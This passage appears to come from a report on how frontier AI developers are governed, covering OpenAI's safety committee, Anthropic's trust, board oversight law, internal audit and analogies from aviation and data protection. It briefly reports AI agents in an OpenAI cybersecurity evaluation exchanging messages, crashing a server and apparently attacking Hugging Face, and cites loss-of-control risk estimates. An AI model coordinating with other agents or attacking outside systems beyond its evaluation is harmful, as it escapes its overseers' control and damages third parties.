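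The notice requirement covers changes to the safety committee's authority, but it doesn't require OpenAI to tell the state when the committee objects to a release or stops asking questions. Senior company executives must be available to meet California's officials quarterly, and members of the nonprofit's Mission & Strategy Committee must be available twice a year, but the agreement doesn't mention meetings with the safety committee. An official who wanted to know how often the safety committee had objected would have to ask.

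The mission-only rule is also difficult to enforce in court. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits everyone, and a director could honestly believe that releasing a model early serves it, for instance by funding research. To prove a breach, the state would have to show that the director was actually thinking about revenue. The rule probably has more effect in board meetings than in court. If management presents a launch's expected sales alongside the safety findings, a lawyer or committee member can object that the directors are not allowed to consider the sales.

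### Has the committee used its powers?

In November 2025, Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever held up a release, because its proceedings were confidential. Six months later, under oath in Musk's lawsuit, he disclosed the two formal requests for delay. He also said that nobody had pushed back, according to Not For Private Gain. Management may have complied because it respects the committee, or because the delays were short and caused little disruption. Without the dates or the names of the models, outsiders can't tell which. This information came out only through a private lawsuit, since the state agreements had not required OpenAI to disclose it.

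The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 exposed a different limitation. The committee's authority covers development as well as release, but a part-time committee will struggle to intervene in a test that the company's own engineers consider routine. In May, OpenAI staff had noticed agents exchanging messages but did not understand what it meant. On 27 June, the staff responding to suspicious activity linked it to a cybersecurity evaluation but advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required". The company resumed such tests on 7 July, after patching a server that the agents had crashed. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about these earlier failures. OpenAI said after the attack that the committee would oversee the investigation.

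It is also unclear what the committee did about GPT-6.1 Astra, the model OpenAI held back that September. Beaumont's account of the delay does not mention the committee. The committee may have pressed for the delay, or management may have acted before the committee needed to.

The committee now has more technical expertise. On 9 September, the OpenAI Foundation, as the nonprofit is now called, appointed Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI and later evaluated models for the US government. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three, and wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. He also asked the world to judge developers by behaviour it can verify. His appointment suggests that OpenAI was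 not looking only for a friendly overseer.

His appointment satisfied a requirement in the state agreements for a second director who sits only on the nonprofit's board. The other nine of its eleven directors also sit on the board of the for-profit company, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, an advocacy site critical of the company. These nine must take annual training on their separate duties to the two organizations, and the company's chief compliance officer helps provide it. Some also have business ties to OpenAI. D'Angelo, for example, runs Quora, whose Poe service is a major OpenAI customer.

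This overlap matters because a board normally chooses the members of its committees. The California agreement protects the committee's authority and names its first chair, but it does not guarantee the other members' seats. A board that found the committee inconvenient could leave the committee's powers intact and appoint more agreeable members.

### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic separates its overseers from its directors more sharply. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust is a small group of people who are neither employees nor investors. They hold Class T shares, which pay them nothing but let them elect directors. Anthropic set up the trust in 2023 with a plan for this right to grow in stages, and the trustees can now choose a majority of the seven-member board. Their early choices included Jay Kreps, who ran the software company Confluent, and Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings.

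Anthropic says the trust's other main task is to advise the board and leadership on the benefits and risks of advanced AI. The trustees cannot dismiss the chief executive. They would have to elect directors willing to do so, and those directors would owe their duties to the company and would not take instructions from the trust. The trust is therefore better suited to changing the company's direction over several years than to stopping an imminent launch, except where Anthropic's own policy requires the trust's approval.

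Under the rules Anthropic described in 2023, a large enough supermajority of stockholders can also amend the trust without the trustees' consent, and the majority required rises as the trust gains power. The company called this a failsafe for an experimental design. That makes some sense, because trustees choose their own successors and might choose badly. But it means the trustees can resist investors only while enough investors tolerate it. OpenAI's nonprofit is safer in this respect, because the company cannot reduce the nonprofit's rights over the board without the nonprofit's written approval.

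Also, few people could complain if the trust did nothing. Its founding agreement lets the company and certain large, long-standing stockholders enforce it. They would have a motive to sue trustees for being too strict, but few would sue them for being too lenient. No attorney general has an agreement with Anthropic like the two with OpenAI.

A stock market listing could change who holds the votes. In 2026, Anthropic announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, as a step towards a possible public offering. A company that lists must tell investors what rights each class of shares carries, so the offering should make the terms for changing the trust public, with legal liability for misstatements. Anthropic was also reportedly preparing to give Dario Amodei and the other founders shares with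 extra votes. Those votes could protect the trust from outside investors who disliked it as long as the founders supported it, but might help to end it if the founders changed their minds.

### Boards that answer to founders

Shareholders elect the directors at Meta and at Alphabet, Google's parent company, but the founders hold shares that carry ten votes each. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together control just over half of Alphabet's votes, and Mark Zuckerberg controls about 60% of Meta's. Meta's directors could vote to dismiss Zuckerberg as chief executive, but he could then replace them, so he alone is Meta's winning coalition, in the sense used earlier for political leaders.

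Outsiders have still changed these boards. In 2019, after Facebook (now Meta) mishandled its users' data, the Federal Trade Commission fined it $5 billion and ordered it to create an independent privacy committee of the board. Zuckerberg cannot remove the committee's members alone, because removal requires a supermajority of the directors. This resembles what the attorneys general did at OpenAI. The order's results were mixed. In 2023, the commission accused Meta of not fully complying with it after an independent assessor found gaps in the company's privacy programme, but Meta rejected the accusation.

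To settle a shareholder lawsuit over its antitrust troubles, Alphabet agreed in 2025 to spend $500 million on compliance over ten years and to set up a board committee solely for risk and compliance. Neither committee was designed to decide whether an AI model is safe to release. But the two cases suggest that a founder with a majority of the votes will accept limits on a board to avoid a worse outcome in court.

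### The duty of oversight

Shareholders can sometimes sue directors for ignoring danger. The rule comes from Delaware, whose courts decide many American corporate governance disputes. In *Caremark* (1996), shareholders of a health-care company sued its directors after unlawful payments to doctors cost it about $250 million. The judge thought their case was weak and approved a modest settlement, but wrote that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that keeps them informed about whether the company is obeying the law.

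The Delaware Supreme Court adopted this duty in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). Directors breach it if they make no real attempt to set up a reporting system, or if they have one and consciously ignore the problems it reveals. Either breach requires bad faith, so even serious carelessness is not enough.

For years, courts dismissed nearly all such claims. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) revived them. Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Managers had received repeated positive tests for the bacteria, but the board had no food safety committee, no regular time to discuss food safety and no rule requiring managers to report such results to the board. Blue Bell's lawyers pointed out that the company had to meet government food safety rules and that managers regularly briefed the board on operations. The court replied that food safety was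 "mission critical" for a company that sold only ice cream, so the directors had to make their own effort to monitor it. The court allowed the suit to continue, and the parties settled for $60 million.

The *McDonald's* decision of January 2023 extended the duty to officers, the senior executives who run a company day to day. Shareholders alleged that the head of human resources had ignored signs of widespread sexual harassment and committed harassment himself. The court held that officers must watch for trouble within their area and report serious problems upwards. Weeks later, it dismissed the claims against the directors, who had responded to the warnings. The claim against the officer also failed, because the directors faced no serious liability themselves and so could decide for the company whether to sue him.

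An AI developer's head of safety or chief compliance officer may have a personal legal duty to pass a warning to the board. An ordinary researcher probably has no such duty, and so can't cite one to a manager who would prefer to keep the matter quiet.

### When would a warning create legal exposure?

Suppose the head of safety at a Delaware company sends the board a memo a week before a launch, reporting that staff have not finished the biological weapons tests that the company's published framework requires. California's SB 53 obliges the company to follow that framework, so the memo is a warning that the company is about to break the law.

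After the 2008 financial crisis, a Delaware court dismissed oversight claims against Citigroup's directors over losses on risky mortgages, because misjudging a business risk is not bad faith. A memo stating only that the model seemed dangerous might get similar treatment. A plaintiff could answer that model safety is as central to an AI developer as food safety was to Blue Bell, but the claim would be stronger if the memo named the legal provision that the launch would violate.

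What happens to the memo then largely determines who is exposed, assuming that the launch goes ahead and later costs the company money:

| What happens to the memo | Likely exposure |
|---|---|
| The company has no process for bringing safety problems to the board | Considerable for directors, as in *Marchand* |
| An executive keeps it from the board | Low for directors if the reporting process is otherwise real; possible for the executive |
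| The directors question management, accept a plausible answer and allow the launch | Low, even if the answer proves wrong |
| The directors understand that the launch would break the law and approve it for the revenue | High |

The third row explains much of why directors rarely lose. Almost any sincere response to a warning will protect them, even a mistaken one. After a disaster, someone can usually find a memo that predicted it, but judges are lenient because directors also receive many warnings that come to nothing. If directors risked personal liability over every warning, capable people would refuse to serve, and those who did serve might prefer to receive fewer warnings.

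Shareholders also face procedural obstacles. The claim belongs to the company, so a shareholder must usually show, with specific facts, that the board cannot fairly decide whether to bring it. The shareholder needs those facts before the court orders full disclosure. Shareholders can ask to inspect company records, but since 2025 Delaware has mostly limited this right to formal materials such as minutes and the papers given to directors. An insider who wants a warning to support a later claim should therefore try to get it into the board papers, because shareholders may not be able to obtain a private email to a director.

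Most claims that survive these obstacles end in a settlement. Boeing's directors settled for $237.5 million after two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. Before the crashes, the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety. Meta's current and former directors settled a case over privacy failures for $190 million in 2025, shortly after the trial began. Insurers often pay such sums, and the money goes to the company. People hurt by an unsafe product have no claim under this duty and must rely on other laws.

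OpenAI's nonprofit is an exception to part of this. It has no shareholders, and Delaware's attorney general represents its beneficiaries, whom the Delaware Department of Justice identifies as "all of humanity". The attorney general could sue the nonprofit's directors without owning a share or first showing that the board was unfit to decide whether to sue. The attorney general can also ask a court to change how the board works, and so could act before a neglected warning had caused any harm.

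## What do compliance officers and auditors add?

Directors at an AI developer learn about its risks mainly from the executives they oversee. Bank and airline directors have the same problem, which is partly why those companies employ compliance officers and auditors. OpenAI and Anthropic have started hiring such staff too, although most of the jobs they have advertised concern accounts, computer systems and general compliance. Similar jobs in other industries have a mixed record, and the people in them seem to have had the most influence when management could not easily punish them and an outside authority checked the result.

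### The three lines of defence

Many large companies divide responsibility for risk into three "lines of defence". At a bank, lending officers belong to the first line, because the people who take a risk are responsible for managing it. The risk department is the second line, and it sets lending limits and questions unusually large loans. Internal audit is the third line. An auditor might check two hundred of last year's loans against those limits and report the results to the board.

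*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) maps this model onto an AI developer. Research leads and product managers form the first line, under executives such as the chief technology officer. A risk team and the legal and compliance staff form the second line, as long as they advise and leave the decisions to others. Internal audit is again the third. The EU's Code of Practice divides the work in much the same way.

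Safety teams are harder to assign to one line. They challenge product teams, which is second-line work, but they often also build the safeguards and run the tests, so they would be checking their own work. Schuett notes that such teams rarely see themselves as responsible for risk management, and he leans against giving them the second line's duties. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group fits the second line fairly well because it reviews other people's tests and only makes recommendations. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who shares the final say on releases, works in both the first and second lines.

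The third line exists because a board cannot easily tell whether a reassuring report is true. Schuett (2023) explains in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that a chief risk officer tells the board how large a risk is, while the head of audit tells it how far to trust that account. Suppose a safety team reports that a model scored below the threshold for helping to make biological weapons. Even without repeating the test, an auditor might discover that staff had tested a version trained to refuse dangerous questions, so the low score was weak evidence of what the model could do.

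In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% of those who knew the model said their organisation followed it. In a 2021 survey of 415 heads of audit in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, the figure was 88% overall and 96% among financial institutions.

Schuett found no good study of whether the three lines of defense together reduce risk, but there is some evidence for internal audit alone. For example, a survey of heads of audit at 37 multinationals in Germany found that managers of audited units perceived a larger fall in risk than managers of unaudited units in the same company. However, an audit may make managers feel safer without reducing risk.

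Critics of the model point out that second-line staff often lack the expertise to challenge the first line, or work so closely with it that they come to share its appetite for risk. They may not realise that they see only what the first line chooses to show them. Extra lines can also make everyone less careful. An engineer may skip a check, expecting an auditor to catch any mistake, while the auditor assumes the engineer has already checked.

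### What should an auditor examine, and how often?

In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (December 2025), Gomez, Buick and colleagues set out the choices a developer would face. The first is scope, which they divide into three levels.

A model-level audit checks whether a model behaves as the company believes it does, and whether the tests for dangerous abilities measure the right thing. It is the most direct of the three types, but it needs scarce specialists, can delay a release and goes out of date as people find new ways around the model's safeguards. A system-level audit covers the controls around the model, such as who can access it, what the company logs and how staff respond to an incident. Ordinary IT auditors already know how to do much of this. A governance-level audit checks whether the right people made a decision with the right information.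 It is the cheapest of the three, and its findings stay valid the longest.

Governance audits can miss technical failures, however. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, a credit reporting company that had risk registers and incident policies in 2017 but was hacked through a known software flaw it had left unpatched.

OpenAI's troubles in 2026 were partly failures of the systems around its models. In September, for example, a training run failed to stop automatically. A system-level auditor could have tested the automatic stop before the run without assessing how dangerous the model was.

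A developer can employ its own auditors, hire an outside firm, or do both. Employees know the company and can examine secret material without it leaving the company, but outsiders may doubt their independence. Auditors drawn from the safety teams may also end up reviewing controls they helped design. An outside firm is quicker to arrange and looks more independent, but it knows less about the company and may hope to sell it other services.

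Gomez and colleagues prefer that companies keep a head of audit on staff who can bring in specialists for particular reviews. Companies can change the mix of in-house and outside auditors as they grow. The British bank Monzo outsourced all its internal audit in 2018, then shared the work with outside specialists, and by 2024 did most of it in-house. A mixed arrangement seems right for AI developers, since few people understand both auditing and frontier models. But it makes the head of audit's independence more important, because that person chooses the specialists and decides what they examine.

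Companies typically audit high-risk areas every year and low-risk ones every two or three. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models come out about every 110 days, so a developer could release three between annual audits. They suggest more frequent audits only in exceptional cases, after serious incidents or in areas that change very quickly, because every audit takes up the time of the engineers and safety staff who answer auditors' questions.

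A rapid review of a single urgent problem takes about six to eight weeks. Even that would have been too slow for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released less than four weeks after its first public warning about the model. Software can check some controls continuously, such as whether the company is logging what it should, but someone then has to check the software. Internal audit is therefore better suited to assessing whether a company's release process works than to deciding whether a particular model should be released.

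**Access.** Professional standards call for auditors to see everything they need. At an AI developer, that could include model weights, which a thief could use to cause great harm. Gomez and colleagues suggest secure rooms, time limits and monitored sessions for the most sensitive material. They recommend that an auditor who still cannot see enough offer only "limited assurance" and explain what was missing.

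An auditor can answer many questions about a safety framework without access to the model's weights. For example, an auditor can learn from interviews, meeting records and incident files whether the Safety Advisory Group saw the test results before a launch. METR used written answers, interviews and a checklist to review Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, and identified where the evidence was strong or limited.

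Schuett expects auditors to meet resistance from executives and senior researchers, especially if their findings delay a release. He also warns that management often finds informal ways to influence formally independent auditors. AI auditors also have no settled method to apply, whereas financial auditors compare a company's books with detailed accounting rules. An AI auditor can establish whether staff ran the tests they promised, but would struggle to prove that those tests were good enough, because an executive who disagreed could reasonably question the standard used.

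### Who does this work at AI developers?

Scott Schools became OpenAI's first chief compliance officer in October 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hires Former Uber Executive as Chief Compliance Officer* (2024). He had held a similar post at Uber and, before that, was a senior official at the US Justice Department. OpenAI (2024) announced that he would "collaborate with our Board of Directors" but did not say who he would report to or whether the board would have a say in dismissing him.

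OpenAI now has an internal audit team, though no frontier developer seemed to have such a function when Schuett wrote his article on internal audit. In a job advertisement for an *Operations & Compliance Audit Leader*, the company describes a new team that is building its function "from the ground up" and will support reporting to executives, regulators and the board. It lists the post under its finance department. A second post, *Cybersecurity & Technology Audit Leader*, covers risks from AI, including model governance and human oversight.

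Neither advertisement mentions the Preparedness Framework. The technology auditor's duties are broad enough to include it, but someone would have to put it in the audit plan. OpenAI also wants both auditors to have a "business-enabling mindset". This is an odd quality to stress in someone who may have to tell the board that a launch broke the rules, though the phrase is common in corporate hiring and an auditor who obstructs everything is of little use.

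Anthropic has an internal audit team with its own head. Much of the team's known work concerns the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SOX), a 2002 US law requiring listed companies to show that their financial reporting is reliable. Anthropic's job listing *Head of IT SOX* is for someone to test the computer systems behind the company's accounts and report on them to the board and its audit committee. The timing of this hiring fits Anthropic's plans to sell shares to the public. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* reports that the company publicly filed its registration statement on 26 October 2026.

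The most relevant job at either company may be in the second line. According to Anthropic's *Lead, Security Controls Assurance*, the company's security compliance team turns "regulatory, customer, and voluntary obligations into controls that teams act on". This is close to what carrying an outside commitment into a company means, although the team deals with security and the advertised post, which pays $410,000 to $510,000, starts with financial systems. Anthropic expects the successful candidate to know where the team's own monitoring ends and internal audit's independent testing begins. Another role advertised for the same group involves setting requirements for autonomous AI agents, such as when a person must approve their actions.

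In these advertisements, Anthropic is recruiting well-paid specialists to design its financial controls and others to test them, because investor-protection law requires a listed company to prove that such controls work. No American law yet requires the same proof for the controls that keep a dangerous model from getting out.

Even these two companies appear not to have published the size of their audit teams, the rules for dismissing the head of audit, or an internal audit of their safety frameworks. Google's parent company and Microsoft have long had internal audit units, but Schuett thought in 2022 that such units at big technology companies often neglected AI's risks to society. Very little information is public about comparable staff at xAI, Mistral or DeepSeek.

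### Boeing's engineers and the aviation regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does not have enough staff to check every part of a new airliner, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to approve designs on its behalf. These employees are the closest existing model of an insider with an outside mandate. They act for the government when they decide whether a wing or a computer meets the rules, but the manufacturer pays their salaries.

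The FAA used to appoint individual engineers and deal with them directly. From 2009, Boeing selected and managed its own authorised representatives within a special unit. The unit had roughly 1,500 members, and the FAA office overseeing Boeing had about 45 staff, or one for every 33 members.

Boeing surveyed its representatives in November 2016, while it was seeking approval for the 737 MAX. According to the House transportation committee's final investigation report (2020), 39% of respondents perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% feared consequences for themselves if they reported it. Even without an order to approve something unsafe, an engineer may ask fewer questions knowing that a colleague's schedule depends on the signature and that the colleague's managers also decide the engineer's pay for next year.

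The 737 MAX had new software, MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down based on a reading from a single sensor. Faulty readings activated it in both fatal crashes, in 2018 and 2019. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated unexpectedly, and judged the result catastrophic. The House committee found that several authorised representatives knew of this test, but it found no evidence that anyone had told the FAA.

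The FAA had also been delegating more of the certification work to Boeing. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the agency initially delegated 28 of the aircraft's 87 certification plans, and had delegated 79 of 91 by November 2016. The House committee described cases in which FAA managers sided with Boeing against their own technical experts, so a Boeing engineer who took a concern to the FAA could not be sure of support there either.

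Congress changed the system in December 2020 through the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve each new member of the unit and assign its own specialists to advise those who certify designs. Members may contact the FAA directly. Supervisors at companies that make large airliners face civil penalties if they interfere with members' work, such as by threatening or berating them or assigning them other duties that conflict with certification.

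The reform seems to have helped, though not completely. In 2021, before the FAA began approving members individually, it interviewed 32 of the roughly 1,400 members, and about a third of those interviewed had concerns about their independence. In February 2024, an expert panel ordered by Congress reported that Boeing's reorganisation of the unit had reduced opportunities for interference. But managers could still retaliate, the panel found, through pay and through the rankings that determine whom the company lays off first.

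An AI regulator could not copy this arrangement directly. Boeing's representatives check designs against detailed federal rules, built up over decades of accidents and tests. A safety researcher at OpenAI with similar authority would mostly have to apply OpenAI's own framework. No US agency has to approve a frontier model before its release, so there is also no approval to delegate.

The conflict of interest would carry over to AI developers almost unchanged, and so would some of the remedies. A government could require developers to let named safety staff speak to its experts without asking management first, even before both sides had worked out what a good test looks like. The government would need enough experts to understand what those staff told them.

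### Data protection officers

European law gives one kind of insider, the data protection officer, unusually strong protection. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in 2018, requires public bodies and companies that handle sensitive data or monitor people on a large scale to appoint one. The officer advises the organisation, monitors whether it obeys the law and acts as the regulator's contact.

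Under Article 38, the employer may not tell the officer how to carry out these tasks, or dismiss or penalise the officer for performing them. The employer must provide the resources the job needs. The officer reports directly to the highest level of management and may not hold another role that creates a conflict of interest. An employer that breaks these rules risks a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

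Regulators have enforced the ban on conflicts of interest. In 2020, Belgium's data protection authority fined the telecoms company Proximus €50,000 because its data protection officer also ran its compliance, risk management and audit departments, and would have had to judge decisions made there. In the three lines model, this made one person responsible for much of the second line and for the third.

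The GDPR's protection against dismissal has limits. In 2018, the German company Leistritz dismissed its data protection officer, saying it was restructuring and would outsource the work. The dismissal was invalid under German law, which allows employers to dismiss these officers only for a serious reason. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice confirmed that member states may give officers this stronger protection. In a country without such a law, an officer would have to show that the restructuring was really a punishment. Safety staff at an AI developer could face the same difficulty if management disbanded their team after a disagreement.

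In 2023, 25 European data protection authorities surveyed data protection officers and their employers and received more than 17,000 replies. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the authorities, published the results in January 2024. Most respondents said that officers had the necessary skills, received regular training and had clearly defined tasks. But the authorities also found that some officers had too few resources, had conflicting roles or did not report regularly to top management, and that some organisations had not appointed an officer even though the law required it.

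The survey results are probably somewhat too favourable, since employers and their officers had reason to give a regulator reassuring answers. The survey also did not measure whether organisations with well-protected officers break the law less often. An officer can be secure in the job and still have little effect, because under Article 38 management must involve the officer in data protection matters but can reject the advice.

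This model may be the easiest of the four to transfer to AI, because Article 38 mostly protects the officer and does little to prescribe their advice. A legislature could therefore forbid companies to dismiss a safety officer for reporting a failed test, even if it had not yet decided which tests every company should run. The EU Code discourages retaliation and requires an executive to monitor risk independently of research, but it does not protect that executive's job in the same way. AI safety staff also lack the years of guidance and court decisions that data protection officers can draw on.

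### Promises without penalties

The chemical industry came under heavy pressure to improve after a leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. In the United States, the Chemical Manufacturers Association launched a programme called Responsible Care in 1989 and required its members to take part. Companies promised to follow codes on matters such as pollution and accident prevention, and appointed coordinators to implement them. The association could in principle expel a company that ignored the codes, but outsiders did not check compliance at first and expulsion was not a serious threat.

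King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members reduced their pollution faster than other chemical companies. They used the annual toxic emissions reports required by US law, covering about 3,600 facilities from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and type of business.

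The industry became cleaner over the period, but members did not improve faster than non-members, and some results suggested that they improved more slowly. Companies that joined also tended to pollute more for their size to begin with, possibly because they had more to gain from a better reputation. King and Lenox concluded that it is hard for an industry to regulate itself effectively without explicit sanctions.

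Such a comparison is inconclusive because companies that chose to join may have differed in ways the data did not capture. Later work tried to account for these differences. In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) estimated that participation raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% relative to similar plants outside the programme. In a companion study, however, they estimated that participation reduced accidents by about 69%.

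The difference between the two results may be explained by who is harmed. An explosion destroys the company's own plant and may kill its workers, while neighbours bear much of the harm from routine pollution. Managers may have been more willing to listen to coordinators when a promise also protected the company. Similarly, compliance staff at an AI developer would probably have more success in preventing the theft of model weights, which are valuable to the company, than in delaying a popular product to protect people outside it.

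Like early Responsible Care, the voluntary AI pledges carry no formal penalty for signatories that neglect them. They are harder to study because no law requires AI developers to report a common measure of danger every year. If a developer that signed the White House accord became no safer than one that did not, researchers would struggle to show it.

### When do companies police themselves?

Since 1995, the US Environmental Protection Agency has reduced or waived some penalties for companies that discover their own violations, report them promptly and fix them. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) treated joining this scheme as a commitment to the agency to self-regulate. They followed industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003 to see which ones improved their compliance practices and results.

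Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and less likely if they had committed under an explicit threat of sanctions or had a poor compliance record. Close inspection is also a kind of threat, but Short and Toffel's explanation for its different effect is that a company which volunteers under immediate threat may mainly want the threat to go away, whereas regular inspection reminds a company already willing to comply that the subject matters.

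Regulators had not chosen the facilities in the study at random for inspection, so some of the difference between them may have other causes. The study also did not examine how the companies worked internally, so it cannot show whether a compliance officer made the difference at any of them. It is still good evidence against relying on self-policing to reform the worst companies. A regulator that accepts a promise from a developer with a bad safety record should probably inspect that developer more often.

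AI regulators can't yet carry out the routine inspections that clean-air officials could. An air inspector can compare a measured emission with a legal limit. The EU's AI Office has only recently begun using its powers, and it has to assess tests that developers are still improving. It could start with promises that are easier to verify, such as a company's promise to report incidents on time or to give its evaluators a certain amount of computing power.

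### What gives these jobs influence?

The four cases suggest that influence depends on at least three protections: a secure job, a way around management, and a regulator who checks.

| Case | Secure job? | Way around management? | Does a regulator check? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing before the 2020 reform | Little protection | Weak in practice | Yes, with a small office | Engineers reported pressure; a serious test result did not reach the FAA |
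| Boeing after it | Interference is illegal, but Boeing sets pay | Direct contact with the FAA | FAA approves each new member | Less room for interference, but retaliation remained possible |
| Data protection officers | Yes, for doing their tasks | Contact with the regulator | Yes, with fines | Mostly favourable survey answers; gaps in resources and independence |
| Responsible Care in the 1990s | Not required | Not required | Not for the programme's codes | No faster fall in pollution |
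| Self-policing under the Clean Air Act | Not studied | Company reports to the regulator | Yes, to varying degrees | Better follow-through under closer watch |

The evidence is strongest for outside checking by a regulator. Only the chemical and clean-air studies compared companies' later conduct statistically, and both sets of results were consistent with this checking making a difference. The evidence for secure jobs and direct reporting lines comes from surveys and from investigations of a disaster. These explain convincingly how pressure works, but nobody has measured how many bad decisions such protections prevent.

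The protections also depend on one another. Boeing's engineers worked for a regulator that had too few people and sometimes overruled its own experts, so a better reporting line alone might not have prevented the 737 MAX crashes. Conversely, a regulator that inspects diligently but hears only from management may never learn which questions to ask unless a protected insider tells it where to look.

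An AI developer could adopt some of this without waiting for agreed standards. The board's audit committee could control the hiring, pay and dismissal of the head of audit, and put the safety framework in the annual audit plan. The auditors could then check whether testers got the time the company promised them, whether the Safety Advisory Group saw complete results, and whether executives recorded their reasons when they went ahead anyway. If the company had to send those findings to a regulator, executives would find it harder to ignore them.

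## Why do safety and ethics staff lose influence?

Few AI developers seem to have given their safety staff the job protection that European law gives data protection officers. Even staff who keep their jobs can lose influence if the company splits up their team, moves their manager, sets a launch date that leaves too little time for their tests, or rewrites the policy they enforce. Technology company employees described most of these problems to researchers several years before the recent departures from OpenAI and Anthropic.

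### What staff told researchers

The first studies were about ethics staff, at a time when companies worried mainly about biased algorithms and the misuse of personal data. For *Owning Ethics*, Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) interviewed 17 people at companies with more than 1,000 employees and a base or large office in California, and also drew on their own fieldwork in the industry. Nearly all the interviewees said a main reason their jobs existed was outside pressure, which had grown after scandals such as Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook data in elections.

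Safety and ethics staff had to work with colleagues who tended to believe that talented engineers were the best judges of a product's dangers, that most problems had a technical solution, and that the market would reward the right solution. An engineer could, for instance, dismiss a possible harm as technically unrealistic. One interviewee said that ethics "never makes you money" but can save a company a lot of money. Executives understand that argument, but it probably works only while they expect a scandal.

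*Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020) found a similar dependence on outside pressure in interviews with 26 people at 19 organisations in late 2019. Most often, an organisation acted only when journalists or regulators pushed it. Some interviewees got attention in meetings by asking what would happen if the investigative news site ProPublica found out. Eleven of the 26 did responsible AI work as volunteers, on top of their official jobs. In several cases, a company set up a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in a model about to go into use.

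Ethics staff can lack influence even when they have a permanent team. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) is based on interviews with 25 people, mostly current or former ethics staff at technology companies. The researchers contacted more than 150 people, but many declined, some because of confidentiality agreements. The interviewees said their colleagues were usually friendly, but they had no authority to require changes and had to persuade one product team at a time. One interviewee avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and offered to help make a better product.

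This kind of persuasion often failed because of launch dates. Product teams tended to ask for an ethics review after they had trained a model, when there was little time to change it. Employees also earned promotions by improving measures such as revenue or monthly users, and ethics staff rarely had a comparable measure of their own. When they gave engineers a tool for testing fairness, the engineers asked whether the target was 80% or 85%, and often there was no clear answer. Frequent reorganisations, which gave one intern three bosses in three months, also kept working relationships from lasting.

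Another interviewee, who had started his company's AI ethics work, left because he expected to find a serious problem near a launch and have to blow the whistle without protection.

Ali and colleagues also heard that unclear law made it hard to convince a company that it had to do anything. By contrast, earlier research on corporate privacy officers, which Rakova and colleagues discuss, found that vague rules gave these officers power because companies relied on their judgement. The difference may be that the privacy officers' companies faced an active regulator, the Federal Trade Commission, since a vague rule helps a specialist if executives are afraid of getting it wrong.

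These three studies predate today's safety teams. Most of the people in them worked on problems such as bias, and they had no published framework to cite. A frontier safety team has at least one advantage, because its framework sets a threshold that the team can cite when an engineer asks what the target is.

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025. It found that companies had increasingly adopted written policies and oversight boards, and that some employees' performance targets now included documentation. But more than 120 of the studies found that even the people responsible for this work often lacked the necessary expertise, and support from management remained uneven. Only nine of the studies included participants from Asia, so the review is little help in understanding developers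 such as DeepSeek or Alibaba.

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is the recent interview study that comes closest to frontier developers, though its topic was AI systems that could take over AI research. Of the 25 researchers interviewed in August and September 2025, seven worked at frontier developers and four had left one. Current employees described regular discussion of the risks, and one was impressed that the company's leaders raised the subject themselves. The study was not designed to find out whether such discussions change decisions. What companies have done with their safety teams is better evidence on that question.

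### Splitting up the team

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023, to work out how to control AI systems far more capable than people. It publicly promised the team, over four years, 20% of the computing power it had already secured. Ten months later, the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned and the company dissolved the team. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reported Leike's complaint that safety culture had lost out to new products. Leike also said his team had struggled to get computing power, and Fortune later reported that it never received the promised 20%.

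OpenAI had not said how it would calculate the share or when in the four years the team would get it, so the company could turn down any particular request without clearly breaking its promise. Still, this was an unusually direct test of whether insiders can enforce a public commitment, because the team itself stood to receive what the company had promised. Its members knew better than anyone whether OpenAI was keeping the promise, and its leaders ended up resigning.

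The co-founder John Schulman took over the alignment work, then left for Anthropic that August. In October 2024, Miles Brundage resigned and OpenAI disbanded the AGI Readiness team he led, which had advised on how prepared the company and the world were for AI as capable as humans. Brundage wrote that no frontier developer was ready, but said he was leaving mainly for more independence and freedom to publish.

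In February 2026, OpenAI disbanded its Mission Alignment team after about 16 months. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became the company's "chief futurist", and its six or seven members moved to other groups. The team had worked on explaining the company's mission to employees and the public, so losing it did not necessarily make any model more dangerous. The loss of the Superalignment team was more serious because that team did technical research that a company would need in order to keep its promises about very capable models.

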